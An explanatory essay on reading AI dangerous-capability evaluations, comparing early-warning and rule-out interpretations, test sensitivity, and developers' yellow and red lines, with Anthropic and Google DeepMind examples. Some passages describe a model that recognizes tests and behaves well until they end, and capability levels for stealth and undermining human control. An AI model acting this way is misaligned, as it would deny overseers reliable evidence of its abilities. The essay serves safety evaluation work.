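# Early-warning and rule-out readings of AI evaluation results

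## Dangerous-capability tests and the decisions that depend on them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network without human help. Developers run these tests on their most capable models, usually before release, and government institutes and independent research groups run some of their own. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, which safeguards to put around it, whether to keep training it, and how heavily to guard its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model.

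*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls a skill dangerous only if it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. A model may explain uranium enrichment perfectly well, but its user would still need centrifuges and uranium. So before testers can conclude much from a score, they have to establish who the user is and what that user could already do with a search engine and a textbook.

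### The kinds of test

In a 2024 primer, the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, described the ideal experiment. Researchers would recruit determined people with some time and money but no relevant expertise, give half of them the model, have everyone try to produce and release a chemical or biological weapon, and compare the two groups. That experiment is too dangerous to run, so every real test is a substitute. Close substitutes take months, while quicker ones tend to measure something far removed from what testers care about.

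Question sets are the cheapest kind of test. In a harmless example, testers might show the model a procedure for copying a stretch of bacterial DNA, with one temperature wrong, and ask why the experiment failed. Software can mark the answers, so testers quickly get a score they can compare across models. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of current practice from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists several commonly used sets, including LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research. A good score shows that the model has relevant knowledge, but not whether a novice could use it.

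In an agent task, the model gets a goal and tools, such as a command line, and then works on its own. In SWE-bench, a well-known harmless example, the model receives a report of a real fault in open-source software and has to repair the code. Developers have based decision rules on tests of this type. For example, under the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), a model that succeeded at 50% of a list of autonomy tasks would count as showing early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

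In expert probing, usually called red-teaming, a specialist questions the model for hours or days. For example, a brewing chemist might describe a fermentation that has gone sour, follow up on the model's first answer, catch its mistakes, and judge whether the advice was useful. Anthropic expected to need many dozens of hours per dangerous topic, from world-class experts rather than students. It planned those sessions for models with their safeguards switched on, which tests the safeguards as much as the model. Experts can also probe a model with the safeguards off, so a reader of the results needs to know which they did.

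Human uplift trials come closest to Carnegie's ideal. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. Researchers might ask two groups of beginners to grow a harmless strain of yeast, one group with the model and one with only the internet, and count the successes in each. CSIS describes two real trials with different results. In one, nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had the internet alone. If one person in ten succeeded with the internet alone, that would mean about one in three succeeded with the model. The other trial put 153 people in a laboratory and found no significant effect of AI help on whether they completed a multistage procedure. The results are compatible because writing a protocol and carrying one out are different tasks, but an official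 who saw only the first trial would come away with a very different picture from one who saw only the second.

All of these tests depend on elicitation, which is testers' use of prompts, tools, retries or extra training to bring out what a model can do. A model may fail a task with a basic prompt but pass it with a better prompt or an extra tool. It may also score zero on a task it knows how to do because it has learned to refuse dangerous requests.

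### If-then commitments

Acting on a test score requires a rule that links results to decisions. Most developers have adopted some version of the if-then commitment described in the Carnegie Endowment's primer. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer will delay release or further training until safeguards Y are in place.

In Carnegie's worked example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Once a model has this capability, the developer may offer it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not release the model, or even keep it, until it can.

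Much of the commitment's appeal is political. Someone who expects the capability next year and someone who expects it never to arrive can both sign, because the skeptic expects to have to do little beyond the testing. The commitment also gives security and safety teams a date to work toward and test designers a specific question to answer.

Companies word the "if" differently. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry covers meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Anthropic's 2023 policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Its models at the time were at ASL-2, and ASL-3 would bring much stricter security and deployment rules.

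The "if" in the commitment is whether the model has the capability, but the developer only has test results to go on. The commitment specifies what the developer must do if the model has the capability, but not what anyone may conclude when a test fails to find it. In practice the developer carries on, so a negative result serves as permission to continue.

### Who adopted them, and what the law now requires

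METR, a research group that tests frontier models, introduced the idea of a company safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published its policy that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed by mid-2024. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published by December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

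The twelve frameworks share a label but differ in content. By METR's count, nine define capability thresholds, eight state conditions for halting development, and seven commit to serious elicitation. A framework without a capability threshold has no "if" in the sense above. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five of the largest developers had issued fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, though these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

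Those deadlines come from a few laws, which METR (2026) summarizes in a separate guide. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework and follow it, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold and covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers have had to comply since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules in August 2026.

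New York's RAISE Act is close to the California law but requires faster incident reporting. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened its registration portal, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois has passed a similar law, but its framework duty and yearly independent audit don't start until 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the required procedures and has no duty to judge whether the models are safe.

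There is no federal equivalent. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The Standard's *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards* notes that the accord names no consequences for a company that ignores it.

None of this settles what a test result has to show. California requires developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds but lets them choose the method. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign as a way of complying with the AI Act, requires more. Signatories must define at least one tier of risk that their model has not reached, and must justify to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer can hardly do that without claiming something about what its model cannot do.

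Outsiders find such claims in a few kinds of document. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's abilities and safety tests. A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer argues how much risk its models pose, given their abilities and safeguards. Anthropic (2026) adopted this format in February, when it rewrote its policy. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A system card can contain most of the evidence for a safety case but not the argument, which readers may then supply themselves.

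### From warning signs to low scores

Anthropic's 2023 policy described its tests as conservative "warning signs". Anthropic worried that a company might train a model past a dangerous level before noticing, so it designed its tests to trigger at slightly lower abilities than the ones it feared and planned to repeat them at regular intervals. Testers could begin with a simple test, such as a multiple-choice quiz, and move to harder ones only if the model did well.

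On the same page of the policy, Anthropic also used the same tests to say what a model lacked. It reported that earlier evaluations, one on biological risks and one on autonomy, had shown a model similar to Claude 2 to be "strictly below ASL-3". A few lines later, Anthropic wrote that it is "not currently possible to truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models". These statements are hard to reconcile unless "strictly below" meant only that the tests had not triggered. The ambiguity probably did little harm in 2023, because Anthropic's experts had also worked with the model at length and judged that it posed no significant risk of catastrophe.

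Google DeepMind's first framework used evaluations only for early warning. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) promised "early warning evaluations" that would alert the company when a model was approaching a Critical Capability Level, and said they would be run often enough to give notice before the model reached it. The research behind the framework included methods for estimating how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, which is useful for early warning.

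Meanwhile, developers were starting to use low scores to argue for release. The Carnegie primer observed that evaluations generally aim to argue that a model is reasonably far from the dangerous capability. As the primer described it, evaluators ask the model questions that are easier than the real task, and if it does worse than a person working without AI, they argue that it could not stand in for an expert adviser. The Frontier Model Forum's account of industry practice includes several versions of this argument. A developer can argue that a new model poses acceptable risk because it scores consistently lower on biology questions than an older model already judged safe, or because it can't supply some skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts think a novice attacker would lack.

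By 2025, companies were using tests this way when deciding how to release models. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), records that several companies added safeguards to new models because testing "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. The companies did this without proof that the models could give such help. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but added, as it had in the model's system card, that it was becoming harder to rule this out confidently.

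The change of use required no new kind of test. A developer can give the result of one set of exercises to people with quite different decisions to make. Suppose a model gets one attempt, with standard tools, at breaking into each of 40 simulated company networks, and succeeds at 4. The developer has promised stronger safeguards if a model breaks into 20. It sends its report to two officials in the same government office.

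The official who plans the office's testing has to decide whether to call in the network-defense teams now or wait. The model scored 4 out of 40, which is well short of 20, and the previous model scored 2. The next round of tests is three months away, so she decides to wait for it. Her colleague has to tell the developer whether the office objects to publishing the model's weights, which would let anyone download the model, retrain it and keep it. He looks at the same score, writes that the model is not capable of a serious network attack, and raises no objection.

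Six weeks later, someone outside the company gives the model better tools and ten attempts at each exercise, and the model succeeds at 23 of the exercises. She moves the next test to an earlier date and calls the defense teams. He can't take back the weights, because several thousand people have already downloaded them.

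## Two readings of one score

The official who planned the tests and the colleague who cleared the weights drew different conclusions from the same score of 4 networks out of 40. She concluded that the model would stay below 20 until the next round of tests, while he concluded that it couldn't carry out a serious network attack, whoever had it and whatever tools they gave it. Both were wrong, but she could still correct her mistake.

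*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends asking which propositions a safety evaluation establishes, rather than whether evaluations work. This is useful here because "the model scored below the threshold" is not a conclusion, though it sounds like one. Her conclusion and his each need their own complete sentence.

### What the reader concludes

Under the early-warning reading, a result signals how close a dangerous capability is. If the model sets off the alarm, the reader concludes that this model, or a version the developer trains from it, could reach the red line (the capability threshold that calls for stronger safeguards) before anyone tests again. If there is no alarm, the reader concludes that it's probably safe to wait for the next test. The mistake to avoid is an alarm that comes too late for anyone to prepare. False alarms matter less because each one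 leads only to a round of extra testing. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may deliberately send too many models on for closer assessment, because missing a harmful capability is worse.

Under the rule-out reading, a clean result (any result below the test's threshold, including no successes at all) is evidence that the model lacks the capability. The mistake to avoid is clearing a model that has it. The conclusion has to hold for as long as people rely on it, which is indefinitely if the weights are published, or until the developer withdraws the model or adds safeguards if it runs on the developer's own servers.

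People often confuse both readings with a third claim, that testers have shown the capability is present. The table compares all three.

| | Early-warning reading | Rule-out reading | Capability shown to be present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The model or its successor could reach the red line before the next test, or probably won't | The model lacks the capability, for anyone who will have access to it | The model has the capability |
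| Period | Until the next test | As long as the decision stands | From the test onward, for that model |
| Mistake to avoid | An alarm that comes too late | Clearing a model that has the capability | Announcing a danger that isn't there |
| Decisions it supports | When to test again, when to start building safeguards | Releasing without the stronger safeguards, publishing weights | Lasting restrictions, asking other companies and governments to act |

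Showing that a model has an ability is simpler in one respect than showing that it lacks one, because a model that has done something can do it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, treat a success as a lower bound on a model's abilities. They don't treat a failure as an upper bound, because the model might succeed later with more training, better tools or a different way of asking. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) formally derives a similar asymmetry for a test in which one system checks whether another can draw every distinction that the first can. A pass proves that the examinee can draw at least those distinctions, but doesn't show how many more it can draw. A failure shows a limit only if the examinee was trying to pass.

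Even a success proves only that the model can do the tasks on the test. A model that can break into a simulated network may not be able to break into a real one with people watching it, so anyone claiming that the dangerous capability is present still has to argue that the test result would hold in real conditions.

An alarm therefore doesn't prove that a model has the capability, and failing to rule the capability out doesn't either. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a version the company has since replaced, anticipated a long period in which it could neither show that its models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, it wasn't sure that the model needed them, and it said it might relax them if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic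 put one group of biology tests under the heading "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations", so readers at least know what it wanted the tests for.

Other definitions leave this open. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a dangerous-capability evaluation as assessing whether a system is "approaching (or surpassing)" a threshold. Whether a system is approaching a threshold and whether it has passed it are separate questions, and a test may be useful for one but not the other.

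### Sensitivity and specificity

How much a result should change anyone's mind depends on the test's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of models with the capability that the test flags, and specificity is the share of models without the capability that it doesn't flag. Doctors use the same two figures for diagnostic tests.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have some dangerous capability. The prior, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen model has it before testing, is 10%. Suppose also that the test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%.

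| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the capability | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Lacks the capability | 360 | 540 | 900 |
| Total | 455 | 545 | 1,000 |

Of the 545 models with clean results, 5 have the capability, or about 0.9%. Of the 455 that set off the alarm, 95 have it, or about 21%. A clean result therefore cuts the probability from 10% to less than a tenth of that, while an alarm only about doubles it. A developer who took every alarm as proof of danger would be wrong nearly four times in five, so the proper response to an alarm is to run a better test.

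Now suppose the sensitivity is only 50%. The test misses 50 of the 100 capable models, so there are 590 clean results, and about 8.5% of them belong to models with the capability. The developer therefore learns very little from a clean result.

The general rule is easiest to state in odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. To get the odds after a clean result, multiply the old odds by

(1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

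With a sensitivity of 95%, that factor is 0.05/0.60, or one twelfth, and the odds fall to 1 in favor and 108 against. With a sensitivity of 50%, it is five sixths, which hardly changes the odds. After an alarm, the factor is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which in the original example is 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4.

Raising the specificity to 90% and leaving the sensitivity at 95% would raise the probability after an alarm from 21% to 51%, but would lower the probability after a clean result only from 0.9% to 0.6%. So sensitivity matters most to someone who wants to rely on a clean result, and specificity to someone who wants to announce a danger. Testers can also raise one and lower the other by moving the alarm threshold. If the developer in the network example had set its threshold at 3 successes instead of 20, the model would have triggered the alarm on the day of the test, but many harmless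 models presumably would have triggered it too.

A test that is much easier than the real task tends to have high sensitivity and low specificity. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, under which developers should state what scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability and whether they chose those scores before running the test. Its example answer describes a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60% (unrelated to the 60% specificity above). A model that scores below 60% would almost certainly lack expert-level skill, since answering multiple-choice questions is probably far easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score above 60% would be only minor evidence of the skill, and the model would need more testing. The fictional developer in the example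 also expresses doubt about the test because about 30% of the questions cover techniques that most attackers would never use.

The sensitivity of an AI evaluation is hard to measure. Doctors can try a test on patients whose illness they have confirmed by other means. But AI testers have few or no models with a confirmed dangerous capability, so a figure such as 95% is usually based on someone's judgment. Sensitivity also depends on how many tasks the testers set and how many attempts they allow.

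It need not be a fixed property of the test either. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives a related calculation of whether a model is secretly malicious. Suppose a malicious model would misbehave on a random 1% of tasks. Starting from even odds, roughly a thousand clean tests would bring the odds of malice below 1 in 20,000. This calculation assumes the model has no strategy. If the model could recognize a test and behave well until it was over, a thousand clean tests would provide little more evidence than one.

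### Silence until the next test

In practice, the two readings overlap. When a test produces no alarm, the developer continues to train the model and sell access to it. The developer can justify this only by assuming that the model lacks the capability now and will still lack it at the next test. The absence of an alarm is therefore also a rule-out claim, one that holds only until the next test.

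Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the early-warning tests of the company's first framework and also uses them to clear models. If the assessment indicates that a model hasn't reached any of the framework's capability levels, Google deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment, reasoning that the model shouldn't have the abilities needed to cause severe harm. For later versions of a model, it may run lighter versions of the same tests to "confirm a model remains below" those levels. This second use isn't improper, and Google allows for more frequent testing if progress speeds up. But the phrase "early warning evaluations" describes only one of the tests' two uses.

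Barnett and Thiergart describe the arrangement as a series of overlapping periods, each starting with a test, during which the developer assumes it can safely keep scaling up. Confidence in that assumption fades toward the end of each period, and the next test is supposed to happen before the period ends. They describe two ways this can fail. The dangerous capability may follow its warning signs so quickly that it appears between tests. It may also appear with or before the expected warning signs, in which case testing more often gives no extra time to prepare.

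Even so, either reading can be true while the other is false, because they cover different things. A silent alarm covers all the versions the developer will train over the next few months. A rule-out for published weights covers one finished model, in the hands of people the developer has never met, using tools that nobody has built yet. A finished model might stay harmless forever while its successor crosses the red line next month. A developer might also be right that none of its own models will cross before March, and still be wrong to publish the weights in January.

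The two readings also give different probabilities. In the earlier example of 1,000 models and a test with 95% sensitivity, 900 models lack the capability today. Suppose 50 of them will gain it through further training before the next test, and 30 of those 50 are already good enough to set off the alarm. The other 20 get clean results. The 545 clean results then include 5 models that have the capability today and 20 that will soon gain it. The chance that a model with a clean result has the capability today is still 0.9%, but the chance that it will have it by the next test is 25 in 545, or about 4.6%. Anyone who quotes a probability for a clean result therefore has to say whether it refers to having the capability today or by the next test.

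Rule-out claims can also be limited in time. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", meaning better prompts, tools and fine-tuning that a moderately resourced group could use. It also had to forecast informally how test results would change before the next full round. Anthropic had to run a new round when a model was notably more capable than the last fully tested model, which it defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation.

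Under that policy, if Anthropic couldn't make its case with good evidence, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. With a pure alarm, a developer acts only when the alarm goes off. Suppose someone discovers after a test that half of the 40 simulated networks were offline, so no model could have broken into them. A developer following a pure alarm rule carries on unless someone intervenes, because nothing has triggered. The 2025 policy requires the developer to repeat the test or bring in the safeguards, because it has lost its evidence. This seems to me the most practical difference between the readings, and it's easy to miss because both lead to the same decision when the test works and the score is low.

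### Limit evals

A rule-out needs a test that very few capable models could fail, and ideally one cheap enough to run on every new model. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests starting instead with "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that someone could, in principle, run and use for decisions within a year or so. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through all of a safe task that is just as difficult. For hacking, experts as skilled as those a moderately resourced government employs would use the model to attempt difficult attacks on consenting organizations. For persuasion, a campaign professional would use the model to try to change votes for less money than the best existing methods cost.

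An old precedent is the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information, to find out how easily other countries might do it.

A model that passes a limit eval might still lack the dangerous capability, because a controlled trial is easier than the real world. Karnofsky argues that no one would have a practical way left to check. He thinks the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has it, and accept the burden of the safeguards.

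Such tests can't be run on every model. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial on biological risk and reported in February 2026 that the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models become available before such long studies finish. Testers more often use a limit eval as a target for tests that are easier to run. They ask what a model would need to be able to do to pass the hard test, then test for that directly. If the model does badly, they have evidence that it would fail the hard test too.

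A rule-out reading works only if failing the quick test strongly predicts failing the hard one. Suppose the hard test is whether a model can talk a beginner through rebuilding a motorcycle engine, and the quick test is a written quiz on how tight each bolt should be. A model could score 20% on the quiz and still get the beginner through the rebuild, because the beginner can look up the figures in the manual. A better quiz would cover things the manual leaves out, such as what to do when a bolt head shears off. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same point about tests of biological skills. If experts pick the wrong obstacle to test, a model may fail and still help an attacker in ways no one evaluated. An attacker might also combine two models, each of which fails on its own.

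One way to protect the premise is to use an early stage of the hard test as the easier test. A model that can't help the beginner take the engine out of the frame won't be able to help them rebuild it. Anthropic's 2025 policy did something close to this for its two thresholds on automated AI research, the lower of which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic considered it enough to check whether a model could handle a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks, since a model that couldn't would also be unable to do a researcher's job. Once a model could handle them, the check could no longer rule out the larger ability, and Anthropic would have to start testing for the full threshold.

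Testers can also check the premise by running both tests on the same models, and the Forum suggests using realistic simulations to calibrate cheaper tests when the data exist. But testers can't learn how often the cheap test misses a capable model from models that fail both tests. They need a model that passes the hard test, and until there is one, only argument supports the premise. I don't see a way around this except accepting more false alarms.

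### Awkward cases

Some tests fit the definitions badly, and they are common enough to be worth working through.

If every new model passes an easy test, and passing sets off the alarm, the test has 100% sensitivity and zero specificity. All 1,000 models in the example would trigger it, so the chance that any one of them has the capability would stay at 10%. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that easy tests would stop giving either reassurance or clear signs of danger as models improved. Anthropic had reached that point in biology by February 2026. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. An easy test gives an early warning when models first pass it, but after that developers need a harder one. They might still keep the old test for small, cheap models,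 since a model that fails it is probably a long way from being dangerous.

A very hard test that no model passes has the opposite fault. Suppose it never gives a false alarm but catches only 5 of the 100 capable models. A pass would prove that a model is capable. A clean result would lower the probability that it is capable only from 10% to about 9.5%, and a string of clean results across several models would look far more reassuring than it was.

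How to read a score depends on whether the test is harder than the danger itself. A model might fail to break into a well-defended bank but easily break into a small hospital running ten-year-old software. If the worry is the hospital, failing the bank test rules nothing out, and by the time a model passed it, attacks on hospitals would already have started. A limit eval is also very hard, but its designers try to match the difficulty of the real danger, so failing it is evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, provided that the testers made a serious effort to get the model to pass. Testers can still get early warning from an overly hard test by recording partial progress. If a model completes two of the ten steps of an attack in spring and six in the fall, the increase is a warning, even though the model failed to complete the attack both times.

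The last case is a test that a developer runs once, before release, and never repeats. The early-warning reading, "probably not before the next test", has no meaning here because there is no next test. The rule-out reading still partly applies. The weights stay the same after release, but the prompts and tools that people use with them improve, often quickly. The Frontier Model Forum suggests either leaving room for such improvements when setting the threshold or treating results as valid only for a limited time. A clean result from a single test can therefore support a decision the developer can reverse, such as offering the model through its own servers, more easily than one it can't. A success, however, doesn't need to be repeated. If the model had broken into 30 of the 40 networks on the first day, the official who had to think about the weights could have objected that afternoon.

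## Yellow lines, red lines and the distance between them

A developer that wants safeguards in place before a model becomes dangerous has to start preparing them earlier. The yellow line is the test score at which it must start. It is set below the red line, and the distance between the two is the safety buffer. The developer in the network example had only one line, at 20 networks out of 40, so it did not have to do anything when the model scored 4. With a yellow line at 4, it would have had to start preparing immediately.

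Developers agree that a yellow line belongs below the red one. They differ on what it means when a model crosses it.

### One name for two lines

Anthropic staff used "yellow line" for the score past which the company could no longer rule out that a model had a red-line capability. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the Anthropic team that stress-tests the company's own safety work, explained the usage in 2024. A line of this kind applies to the model being tested.

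In May 2024, while revising its first policy, Anthropic committed to demonstrating that its models lacked the red-line capabilities, or else acting as if they had them. Red-line tests are slow and awkward to run, so the company also wanted yellow-line tests that were easier to run. According to an employee, these were designed so that any model that failed the yellow-line test would also fail the red-line test. In one exercise, the model was supposed to register a misspelled version of Anthropic's web address. The yellow-line version left that step out because the supply of good misspellings is limited. If a model passed the yellow-line test, Anthropic would have to pause training and deployment until it had either brought in stricter safeguards or shown with new tests that the model was still below the red line.

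Google DeepMind's equivalent of a yellow line is the alert threshold. Google designs it to flag that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level (its name for a red line) before the next full assessment. The concern is about later models or later versions of the tested one.

An invented case shows how far apart the two lines can be. Suppose the red line is the ability to do hacking tasks that take a skilled person 32 hours, and that outsiders with better tools could get the model through tasks twice as long as the testers can. A model that manages 16-hour tasks in the test might then already be at the red line, so 16 hours is the yellow line in Anthropic's sense. If models are improving quickly and the next test is six months off, Google's kind of line has to be much lower, perhaps 6 hours. A model that manages 8-hour tasks is between the two lines, so its developer can rule out the red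 line for this model but can't assume that the next one will stay below it.

Someone who hears only that a model "crossed the yellow line" can't tell whether the developer should start building safeguards (Google's sense) or should already have them unless a better test clears the model (Anthropic's sense).

### The Claude 3 Opus line

Readers can easily lose track of these lines, as a dispute over one of Anthropic's yellow lines shows. In its 2024 report on Claude 3 Opus, then its strongest model, Anthropic set a yellow line for autonomy at passing 50% of five tasks, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. The model had ten attempts at each task and passed it by succeeding once.

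This scoring is generous, as it should be for a warning. Suppose a model succeeds at each task in one attempt out of ten. Over ten attempts, its chance of at least one success on a given task is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. It has to pass three of the five tasks to reach 50%, and its chance of doing that is about 77%. So a model that fails nine attempts in ten would usually trigger the warning, and one that fails 19 in 20 would still trigger it about a third of the time.

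Claude 3 Opus stayed below the line, but a critic who compared AI companies' commitments disputed what should have followed if it had reached it. The critic pointed out that Anthropic's 2023 policy had used the same figure, 50% of a list of autonomy tasks, in its definition of ASL-3, the level at which stricter safeguards became mandatory. On that reading, the 50% score was the red line, and Anthropic had quietly changed it to a warning. The critic didn't claim that Anthropic had broken its policy, since no model had reached the score, but argued that the company should have amended the policy openly.

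Hubinger replied that the difference was only in terminology. He said the yellow line itself should trigger the next safety level, because past it Anthropic could no longer rule out the dangerous capability. He put the red line higher, where the capability would definitely be present. The critic was not persuaded, answering that nothing in the original policy let Anthropic use its own judgment about a model that had passed half the tasks.

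A third participant reread the policy and found it muddled. The definition of ASL-3 referred to "the tasks" listed in an appendix. The appendix called the five tasks examples and placeholders, which Anthropic would almost certainly change, and described the tests as warning signs. So the definition seemed to cover a class of two-to-eight-hour tasks, while the Claude 3 Opus report covered five particular ones. On this reading, Anthropic hadn't clearly changed its policy, but either its yellow-line test was poor, or the company had decided that these five tasks were easy examples of their class and hadn't said so.

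The critic accepted this, apologized, and wrote in an October 2024 correction that the policy was ambiguous and did not contain the commitment. The critic later added that another passage of the policy presented the threshold as a way to implement the safety buffer.

The accusation was wrong, but the confusion behind it was reasonable. Several careful readers, one of them on Anthropic's staff, needed a long exchange to work out whether a published number was the yellow line or the red line. The difference would have mattered a good deal if the model had passed a third task. Under the yellow-line rule as the employee described it, Anthropic could have responded with a harder test. If 50% was the red line, only the safeguards would have been enough.

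The same exchange shows how a buffer can make up for a weakness in testing, but only while models are well short of the thresholds. Anthropic had written that it thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. Hubinger restated this more precisely, saying that the testers had left a significant part of the model's ability unused, but that the model was so far from the thresholds that better elicitation probably wouldn't have taken it across.

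### Google's alert thresholds

Version 1.0 of Google's framework, from May 2024, gave each set of early-warning tests a "pass" condition and quantified the buffer. Google aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. It had to be confident that a model would pass the tests before coming within one such interval of a Critical Capability Level. If a model passed before suitable safeguards were ready, Google would pause deployment or development, or add measures such as more precise tests, to make sure that no model reached the critical level without those safeguards.

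Google DeepMind was using the term "alert threshold" by version 2.0, in February 2025. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, keeps the term but loosens the definition. An alert threshold may now draw on expert opinion and other information as well as test scores, and Google sets it "marginally earlier" than the critical level, without giving a figure.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level, analyzes the risk, and writes a response plan. Most plans focus on safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold so that the buffer "remains appropriate."

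Raising a threshold is sensible when the original was too low, since testers learn more about where the danger lies as they go. But it also lets a developer move the threshold each time a model reaches it. To tell which has happened, an outsider would need to see the old threshold, the new one, and a reason for the change that would have been convincing before the model was tested. Anthropic gave a related reason in 2024 for fixing its thresholds in advance. It wrote that clear commitments help a company resist commercial pressure to relax its standards, although the numbers may turn out somewhat crude or arbitrary.

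Version 3.1 also makes the buffer harder to check, because the tests no longer run on a fixed schedule. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable in a way that could undermine the case for its safety. The buffer has to last until the next assessment, and nobody outside Google can say when that will be.

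### Tracked Capability Levels

The April 2026 version added Tracked Capability Levels, another set of thresholds below the critical ones. They are closer to lower red lines than to yellow lines, because each marks an ability that could itself cause harm, on a scale that Google calls significant but not severe. A model that reaches one needs proportionate safeguards and a review of the remaining risk. A model that reaches a critical level also needs a safety case.

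Google has defined two such levels so far. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that would do significant harm. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use details of its own situation. A model reaches this second level when its abilities mean that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This definition uses Anthropic's sense of a yellow line, since Google doesn't have to show that the model could undermine human control.

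An alert threshold and a Tracked Capability Level both come before a critical level, but the alert only warns that the critical level may be near, while the tracked level marks a smaller risk that needs addressing in its own right. A model could reach the tracked level for biology and still be years from the critical one, if the next step is much harder. A fast-improving series of models could also set off the alert for a critical level in cybersecurity, where Google has defined no tracked level.

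### The Gemini models

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think were the first models to reach the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Further analysis confirmed that they were below the critical level, at which a model could substantially help with high-impact attacks. Gemini 3 Pro also reached the alert threshold. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, set at the level of an experienced security professional, in an older test set, but solved none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, released it, and kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution.

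The next model repeated the pattern in February 2026. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an archived record of Google's document, lists the cyber alert threshold as reached, the critical level as not reached, and the safeguards as still active. Once several models in a series have crossed a yellow line, another crossing adds little information, and the remaining buffer matters more. Google's scores give a rough idea of that buffer for Gemini 3 Pro, which solved nearly all of the older test set and none of the newer one, but the company did not publish the model's distance from the critical level.

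Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. At first Google DeepMind couldn't rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, but later analysis satisfied the company that it hadn't. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, then came in below the alert threshold, although it was no worse at biology. It did noticeably better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench questions about designing cloning experiments, and showed no significant change on a test of troubleshooting virus experiments. Google's framework had changed, however, and its third version put more weight on the additional harm a model would cause in the real world and less on ability alone.

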